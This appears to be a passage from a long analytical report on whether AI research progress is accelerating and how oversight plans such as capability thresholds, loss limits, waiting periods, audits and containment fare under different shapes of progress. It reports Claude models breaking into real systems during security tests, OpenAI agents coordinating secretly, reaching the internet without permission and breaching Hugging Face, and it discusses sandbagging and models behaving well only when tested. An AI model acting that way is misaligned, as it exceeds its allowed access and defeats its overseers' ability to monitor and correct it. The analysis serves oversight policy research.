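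The calculation also treats every line of code as equally valuable. AI probably helps more with low-stakes code than with code where mistakes have serious consequences, and allowing for this lowers the uplift to between 2.33 and 2.66. AI may also use more lines to do the same job. In METR's trial, developers added between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they could use AI, with a rough central estimate of 1.83. If Anthropic's code now takes 1.83 times as many lines to do the same job, the real increase in output is 4.4 times instead of 8, and the uplift is between 1.84 and 2.08.

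Some of the new code would never have been worth writing by hand. Kwa's examples from METR include a program that diagrams the dependencies between a project's tasks. His colleague Nate Rush suggests that AI code might be 1.5 times as wordy and that about half of it might have very little value. In that case, the eightfold rise in code would amount to only about 2.5 times as much useful code, and the σ = 1 formula would give an uplift of 1.6. Kwa thinks such large corrections are unlikely and settles on an uplift of about 2.5, but Anthropic has published no data that would show whose estimate is closer.

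Research as a whole speeds up less than researchers do, because experiments also need computing. Kwa cites Ryan Greenblatt's rule of thumb that, if computing stays the same, the overall speedup is the researcher uplift raised to the power 0.55. By this rule, an eightfold increase in code, which corresponds to a researcher uplift of 2.83, would speed up research by a factor of 1.77.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from METR's doubling and concludes that it would require a much larger uplift. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment. Some of the growth in model capabilities comes from companies using more training compute, which AI has not sped up, so software progress would have to run perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double. If labour and computing contribute equally to software research, the uplift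 has to be the square of the software speedup. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra puts the uplift at 4 to 9 times at the start, and around 10 now that researchers have used up the easier improvements.

Kwa's 2.5 is well below that. Under Cotra's starting assumptions, it would make software progress about 1.6 times as fast and overall progress only 1.3 to 1.4 times as fast. Part of the gap may come from timing, because Kwa used code from the spring and METR's judgement concerns October. AI may also help with much more than coding. If neither explains the gap, either AI's share of the acceleration is smaller than METR guessed or AECI overstates how much faster the models are improving.

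### What current tests can still measure

On 20 November METR reported on publicly available models. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present evidence from METR's evaluations in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* and warn that the capabilities are getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes an update to METR's time-horizon graph that includes much longer and more open-ended tasks than before. Some capabilities are still improving exponentially.

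The models did worse on work that requires judgement. METR asked them to design evaluations for AI, a normal part of its research, and its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America. Models also graded philosophical arguments worse than people did. These tasks resemble choosing a research direction more than writing code does, and companies can't easily train models on them because no program can score the answers.

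Measurement had already been getting harder. In January 2026 METR (2026) expanded its task set from 170 to 228 and more than doubled the number of tasks that take a person at least eight hours, from 14 to 31. It had timed people on only five of those 31 and used estimates for the rest. Even then, the upper limit for the model Opus 4.5 was 2.3 times the central estimate.

*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that by early March, Opus 4.6 had an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is wide because the model could do nearly everything in the test, which left very few failures for estimating its limit. For example, a model that passes 29 of 31 long tasks could have a true success rate anywhere from about 79% to 99%. If a model passes all of them, the results show only that its limit is beyond the test.

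Harder tests take a long time to make. Having three experts each attempt 100 tasks of 40 hours would take 12,000 hours, or about six years of one person's working time. When models' time horizons double every four months or so, a test that was hard enough when the experts started may be too easy when they finish. Estimating completion times instead takes less work but adds another source of error.

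AECI has the same weakness, and METR notes that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated. Saturation usually hides progress among the most capable models, so it could make the recent acceleration look smaller than it is. But developers also replace benchmarks when models master them, and dprkay suspects that this cycle may push the index towards a straight line however fast the models are improving.

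### Acceleration, possibly with a small step

The three patterns do not fit the data equally well. Assistance by itself can explain the growth in code, AI spending and self-reported productivity, but the old AECI trend should then have continued. That trend probably did not continue, although the low end of METR's range, 1.1, would be close to it. Epoch AI also found acceleration on three of its own measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. A fourth measure, WeirdML V2, did not show the same acceleration, but it had too little early data to detect a change reliably.

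The best evidence for a jump is Mythos Preview, the model Anthropic announced in April 2026. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggests that its lead may be a temporary gain from unusually large training compute, after which progress would slow again. Mowshowitz accepts that the public models alone are consistent with a single step at Mythos and the same rate of progress before and after it.

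The unreleased models weaken that account because they kept improving faster than the old trend. METR judged that they made a lasting change in the trend more plausible than a one-time jump. A jump and a lasting change can also occur together. When dprkay allowed for a jump at Mythos, the later slope was still 1.63 times the earlier one, and 1.69 times if the change in slope began ten weeks after an early version of the model. These fits use few models with wide margins of error, so they can't establish how much of the gain was a one-time jump.

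Anthropic's progress since October 2025 is therefore best described as a change in slope, perhaps with a small step at Mythos. On any reading, the AECI data show no discontinuity of the historical kind. At 1.9 times the old pace, the gain over the year is about 11 months of extra progress. Even if all of it had arrived in one day, it would be less than a tenth of AI Impacts' ten-year minimum.

It is less clear whether the new pace will last. Progress could hold steady at double the old pace even if returns to research effort are too low for it to keep accelerating on its own. Cotra argues that keeping up the present pace would require ever more help from AI, because each improvement makes the next one harder to find. But dprkay suspects that the pace was closer to 1.5 times the old rate for much of 2026 and only recently reached double, which would mean that progress is still accelerating.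 The year to October 2027 should bring about 15 more AECI points if 2026 was a one-time jump, 29 if the new pace holds, and more if the pace is still rising, provided the benchmarks remain hard enough to measure the gains.

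## How oversight plans depend on the shape of progress

Most plans for keeping AI development under human control begin with a safety test of what a model can do. The company compares the result with a limit and adds safeguards, waits or stops if the model comes too close. This works only if the next model resembles the last one tested. If Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as they did before October 2025, a test of the newest one goes out of date in about half the time.

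### How much progress fits between two tests

The progress that can happen between tests is:

untested progress = time between tests × pace of progress

The table measures untested progress by how long it would have taken at the old pace.

| Time between tests | At the old pace | At 3 times the pace | At 10 times the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 6 months | 18 months | 5 years |
| 3 months | 3 months | 9 months | 2.5 years |
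| 1 month | 1 month | 3 months | 10 months |

To keep untested progress to six months' worth at the old pace, a company has to test every two months if progress becomes three times as fast, and every 18 days if it becomes ten times as fast. The pace can also rise between tests. Chan and colleagues forecast a tenfold pace within about 17 months. In their forecast, the first six months contain about six months of progress at today's rate, and the last six contain about 26 months of it.

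A company also needs time to respond to a bad result, so its alarm has to go off some way below the dangerous level:

margin = pace × (time between tests + time to respond)

Suppose a company tests its models every six months and needs another three months to install safeguards. Its alarm then has to be set below the dangerous level of capability by at least as much as models can improve in nine months. On Anthropic's capability index, AECI, that margin is about 11 points if models improve by 15 points a year, about 22 at 29 points a year, and about 113 at 150 points a year, ten times the first rate. A company that expects a steady acceleration can therefore still plan for it by testing more often or setting the alarm lower.

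A true discontinuity can occur between two evaluations, however close together, and exceed any safety margin. The historical record suggests that large discontinuities are rare. But even when the underlying skill improves smoothly, a test that scores only finished tasks can give little warning. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that relevant capabilities and tendencies "might change suddenly with scale".

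### Capability thresholds

The most common plan is to decide in advance which capabilities would be dangerous and what to do if a model acquires one. The grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy notes that 16 AI companies signed safety commitments at a 2024 summit in Seoul. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes one way to test for a dangerous capability. Novices simulate the main steps of a biological attack, some with the model's help and some without, and the assessors compare how often each group succeeds.

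Open Philanthropy argues that people with very different beliefs about AI progress can support such commitments, since nobody has to act until a model crosses the threshold. This holds for disagreements about when the dangerous capability will arrive, but less so for disagreements about how abruptly, because the first model to cross the threshold may be far above it, and safeguards designed for a model slightly above it may then fail.

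Thresholds also depend on accurate tests. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* points out that companies justify releasing models partly by showing an upper limit on the risk. When progress is faster, the tests sooner become too easy to set such a limit.

Anthropic's main safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, includes a threshold for a doubling in the pace of research. A rate of progress takes longer to measure than a level of capability. After three months, a line of models gaining 30 points a year is less than four points ahead of one gaining 15, and measurement error can easily hide that gap. Even with a year of data, METR's estimates of the speedup ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the assumptions.

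Anthropic's public report in August put the company below the threshold of a factor of 2, but Brinsa reports that the private version added, "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. A yes-or-no answer at exactly 2 means very little when the error is this large.

METR calls this an early warning threshold, and crossing it doesn't oblige Anthropic to stop. The AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin complained that version 3 of the policy abandons the company's commitments to slow or stop unilaterally if it can't give enough assurance about risk. He also objected that a second Anthropic framework has no binding rules on how the company uses models internally. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended both changes as necessary for flexibility.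 Flexibility is useful if a threshold turns out to be in the wrong place, but it also means outsiders can't tell beforehand what Anthropic will do when the threshold is crossed.

### Common limits on pretraining loss

In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed limits based on a measurement that doesn't run out as benchmarks do. In pretraining, the stage before reinforcement learning, a language model learns to predict text. Pretraining loss measures how well it predicts text it has not seen:

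loss = −(average of ln p)

Here *p* is the probability the model assigned to the token that actually came next. A loss of 0.7 corresponds to a typical probability of about 50%, and a lower loss means better prediction.

*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes OpenAI's proposal that companies agree not to cross a limit, based on loss and other measurements, until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a specific milestone. Pachocki expects new transformative capabilities when loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, though he does not know what they will be. He also expects current ways of auditing models to become less effective and models to get better at recognising tests.

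OpenAI's data show why Pachocki wants a limit soon. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, examined the loss of 13 OpenAI models on a fixed sample of the company's code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. Models would take eleven months to pass through his window from 0.70 to 0.68 at the earlier rate, but less than seven weeks at the later rate.

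Anthropic's chief science officer replied in December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan (2026) welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but saw three drawbacks in using loss as a limit. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网科技, 2026) describes them.

Loss does not reflect what a model learns in reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's capability index. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that o3 also has roughly the same loss and scores 149. The 22 points between GPT-4o and o3 equal about a year and a half of progress at the old pace. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores only 137, so a limit based on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

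Companies could also get round the limit with almost no effort by changing the training in ways that raise the loss without making the model less capable. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the crude example of a model that never writes the letter Z. It gives probability zero to any text that contains a Z, so its loss is infinite, yet it could be extremely capable. Auditors would spot this trick but would find it harder to judge an unusual training goal or a new way of dividing text into tokens.

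Kaplan's third objection is that companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that act against their developers' intentions. Anthropic uses thousands of training environments for reinforcement learning, and he reports evidence that flawed ones contributed to recent incidents.

Loss per token is also hard to compare across companies, though Davidmanheim thinks this is fixable. Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's. If two models predict a passage equally well overall, but one divides it into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,300, a loss of 0.91 per token for the first is equivalent to 0.70 for the second. A limit shared by all companies would need to measure loss per character or per word.

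Research that continues while a limit is in force may be the most serious problem. Suppose companies keep to a limit for a year while their researchers find improvements worth 15 points that they can't yet use. When the companies lift the limit, or one of them breaks it, the next model could gain all 15 points at once. A limit meant to slow smooth progress would then produce a jump. Fewer unused improvements would accumulate under Pachocki's version because reinforcement learning could continue. Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal, since delay has value even if some catching up follows, but they would also restrict research on better pretraining methods.

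Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, would prefer to cap the amount of computing that companies use, which depends on finding the computers. In *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) worries that plans to monitor only large computing clusters would miss dangerous work, because most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Vladimir Nesov replied that this could be true even if Anthropic's largest models used more.

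### Waiting 60 to 90 days

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei suggests that a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a finished, much stronger model to help build the next one. Kaplan thinks his measures of capability, evasion of monitoring and research speedup could work alongside this wait.

A fixed wait has a useful property when progress accelerates. The table assumes a 75-day wait, with no work on the next model during it.

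| Time to build a generation | Time with the wait | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| 180 days | 255 days | 1.4 times |
| 60 days | 135 days | 2.3 times |
| 14 days | 89 days | 6.4 times |

The faster the company works, the more the wait slows it down. Even if building a model took no time, a 60-day wait would limit the company to six generations a year, and a 90-day wait would limit it to four. In practice, the slowdown would be smaller because staff and older models would keep working during the wait.

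After a jump, evaluators would have two or three months to study the new model before it influenced its successor. This is the plan's main advantage over tests on fixed dates. However, someone has to decide what counts as "much stronger". If a gain of 10 points triggered the wait, a company could avoid it by building a series of models that each gained nine. The rule should compare each new model with the last one that went through a wait.

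Ninety days may also be too short to find a serious fault. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests. The test instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. One of the incidents happened in January 2026, and Anthropic didn't find it until August.

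### Incident reports

California's SB 53 gives companies 15 days to report serious incidents, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives them 72 hours. If progress became ten times faster, 15 days would bring as much progress as five months did before, and 72 hours as much as one month did.

The deadlines start only when the company knows about an incident. Whether or not either law would have covered the January incident, it went unnoticed for at least six months, and the two deadlines differ by only 12 days. Better detection would save far more time than a shorter deadline.

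Detecting incidents is also a very large job. Anthropic first used AI agents to search about 141,000 transcripts but missed a set involving internet access, which its staff later found while gathering transcripts to share with METR. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. A person spending one minute on each flagged transcript would need about 75 working years to read them all. The wider search found no other incidents as serious.

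If progress is gradual, a report about a fault in one model is usually relevant to its successors, and other companies have time to fix the same fault. If progress accelerates, the company may have already replaced the model that the report describes. If progress jumps abruptly, the first incident could be the disaster that reporting was supposed to help prevent.

### Auditors and earlier warning

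Chan and colleagues argue that current reporting laws don't adequately cover how companies use AI in their own research, or don't specify what to measure. They want governments to consider requiring standard figures in three areas:

- how far computing, data and slow processes hold AI research back, and how much extra research effort improves software
- how much of the research AI does and how fast models are improving
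- who decides to give AI systems more access, how people oversee them, and what has gone wrong

The first group includes figures on how companies divide research spending between staff, experiments and AI researchers. These would narrow the dispute over whether software progress can sustain its own acceleration. The second group would show a change in the rate of progress earlier than public models do. But both groups cover past work, so they would record a jump without giving much warning of it.

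Some companies publish figures voluntarily. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers the share of research that AI performs, the oversight of AI agents and the use of computing power. Chan and colleagues call voluntary reporting incomplete and uneven.

They also suggest that outsiders evaluate AI systems before a company uses them internally, or work inside the company as auditors. They compare these auditors to the inspectors the Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at American nuclear power plants. Visiting auditors work too slowly to keep up with rapid progress. METR's study of Anthropic lasted eleven weeks. If progress were twice as fast as before, AI would advance in that time as much as it used to in about five months. A permanent auditor can examine a new model in its first days.

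In October 2026 Anthropic began to give six METR staff nearly the same access to its systems as its own risk assessment team, along with company computers and desks. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis. This clearly improves access, but it is less clear that the public can check the results, given how much Anthropic redacted from METR's study of the company's research speedup.

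### Using AI for safety research

Another plan is to have AI systems do much of the safety research, so that it speeds up along with everything else. Chan and colleagues cite a case in which AI systems, working on their own, found better solutions to one safety problem than human experts had. To keep up, safety research has to speed up as much as capabilities research, and whether it does depends largely on which of the two is easier to check.

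Capability research is often very easy to check, because an AI system can time a piece of code or run a benchmark. Safety researchers more often want to know what a model would do in a situation that nobody has tested. A good test score is weaker evidence of that, because a model that recognises the test may behave well only during it.

Suppose AI makes the easily checked work ten times as fast and doesn't speed up the rest. If 90% of capability research and 60% of safety research is easy to check, then by Amdahl's law capability research would go 5.3 times as fast and safety research 2.2 times as fast. These shares are invented, but capability research would speed up more whenever a larger share of it is easy to check.

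Anyone can check an input that makes a model misbehave, as with a counterexample in mathematics, so AI should speed up the search for faults. Showing that no serious faults remain is much harder. A formal proof would need an exact definition of safe behaviour, which nobody has. A checker can also certify a proof before people understand it, as happened with the machine-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026.

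Present models are still poor at some of this work, such as designing evaluations. They also might not do their best. Anthropic's risk report considers "diffuse sandbagging", in which a model does slightly worse work than it could across many tasks. Such a model could hold back safety research without any single failure that stood out.

If progress is gradual, people can check AI-written safety research and correct the methods as they go. If it accelerates, they have to leave more of the checking to AI. After a jump, a company would have to choose between trusting a new model it doesn't understand and supervising it with a much weaker one.

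### Christiano and Yudkowsky

Researchers argued about the shape of AI progress long before anyone could measure it inside a company. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued for an abrupt change in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). One of his main examples is the human brain, which is only a few times larger than a chimpanzee's and similar in design, yet only humans built spacecraft. He also compared self-improving AI to a nuclear reactor. If each splitting atom causes, on average, slightly less than one more to split, the reaction dies out; if slightly more than one, it keeps growing. The models with a threshold at r = 1 have the same structure.

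Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, defended the idea of a continuous takeoff in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). He expected the world economy to double over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. He argued that before anyone builds an AI system that transforms the economy, somebody will probably build a slightly worse one that is already very valuable. With many companies competing, few large improvements should be left for one of them to find suddenly. He thought the chimpanzee comparison was misleading because evolution had not been selecting for the ability to develop technology, whereas AI developers work directly on useful abilities.

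Even Christiano's version is very fast, since an economy that doubles in four years grows by 19% a year. The dispute is mainly about whether people will have a period in which to learn from powerful but manageable systems.

In 2022 Christiano and Yudkowsky also forecast whether AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano gave it less than an 8% chance, and Yudkowsky gave it more than 16%. AI reached that standard in 2025. This favours Yudkowsky by a factor of about two, but a forecast of a date is weak evidence about whether progress is smooth.

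The measurements at Anthropic seem to fit Christiano's picture better, since they show faster progress with at most a small jump. They don't refute Yudkowsky, whose argument is about systems more advanced than today's. AI research could accelerate smoothly for years and still reach a point where one improvement matters far more than the one before it.

Capability thresholds, loss limits and AI-assisted safety research all rely on something close to Christiano's view, because each uses today's models to prepare for the next ones. Incident reporting relies on it too, since people can learn from early failures only if they survive them. If Yudkowsky is right, developers need methods that work the first time, and he has called for an international halt to large training runs. Davidmanheim reaches a similar conclusion from uncertainty alone, and would stop all training until companies agree on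 rules.

### How much margin there was in October 2026

A plan that relies on warning works only if current models are still some way from being dangerous. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment. They conducted the review for METR and worked only from Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions at its request.

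Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe and less because of safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

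The margin therefore consisted largely of things the models couldn't yet do, so it shrinks faster when progress speeds up. Nobody has published an estimate of its size, but if it was worth 15 points on the capability index, it would last a year at the old pace and about six months at 29 points a year. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

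The review also illustrates how assessments lag behind models, as METR published it three months after the date it covers. By November, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Anthropic had an unreleased model that scored well above Fable 5.2, its strongest public one. A judgement that rests on limited capability has to be made again for each stronger model.

### Plans that work under more than one shape

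| Plan | Gradual progress | Steady acceleration | Abrupt jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | Warn in time if the tests are accurate | Need wider margins and more frequent tests | The first model over the line may be far over it |
| Limits on pretraining loss | Give companies a common stopping point | Slow pretraining but not reinforcement learning | Miss jumps from reinforcement learning, and may cause one when lifted |
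| Wait of 60 to 90 days | Adds a modest delay | Slows development more as models arrive faster | Gives time to study a model before it helps build another |
| Incident reports | Help developers fix the next model | May describe a model already replaced | May come too late |
| Outside audits | Occasional visits are enough | Need permanent staff inside the company | Help if auditors test a model before the company uses it |
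| Standard figures on AI research | Show the trend | Give early evidence of a change in slope | Record the jump afterwards |
| Safety research by AI | People can check most of it | May fall behind capability research | The most useful model is also the least understood |

The waiting period and early access for auditors are the most reliable because they begin when a new model exists, regardless of the date or the size of the improvement. A company that tests every new model before using it internally will catch some jumps that a six-monthly test would miss. Chan and colleagues also suggest limiting how much capabilities may increase within a given time, which would apply equally to one large step and many quick small ones. This limit would still need a measure of capabilities that companies can't easily manipulate.

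Containment also helps under all three shapes, since it doesn't depend on guessing what the next model can do. Chan and colleagues propose that companies run some tests and research systems on networks with no outside connection. In their example, about 1,200 OpenAI agents were supposed to work separately on security tests. The agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, reached the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A physically isolated network would have made the break-in much harder. Isolation would also slow ordinary research, and a far more capable model might find a way out that nobody had considered, so containment works best together with a wait.

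Governments and companies can also decide in advance who may pause an AI research system, how a data centre would do it, and what evidence would justify it. Preparing does little harm if progress stays gradual. Chan and colleagues want emergency plans ready beforehand because a rapid acceleration would leave no time to write and pass a new law. They also warn that a government could misuse such powers, for example by slowing every company except one it favours.
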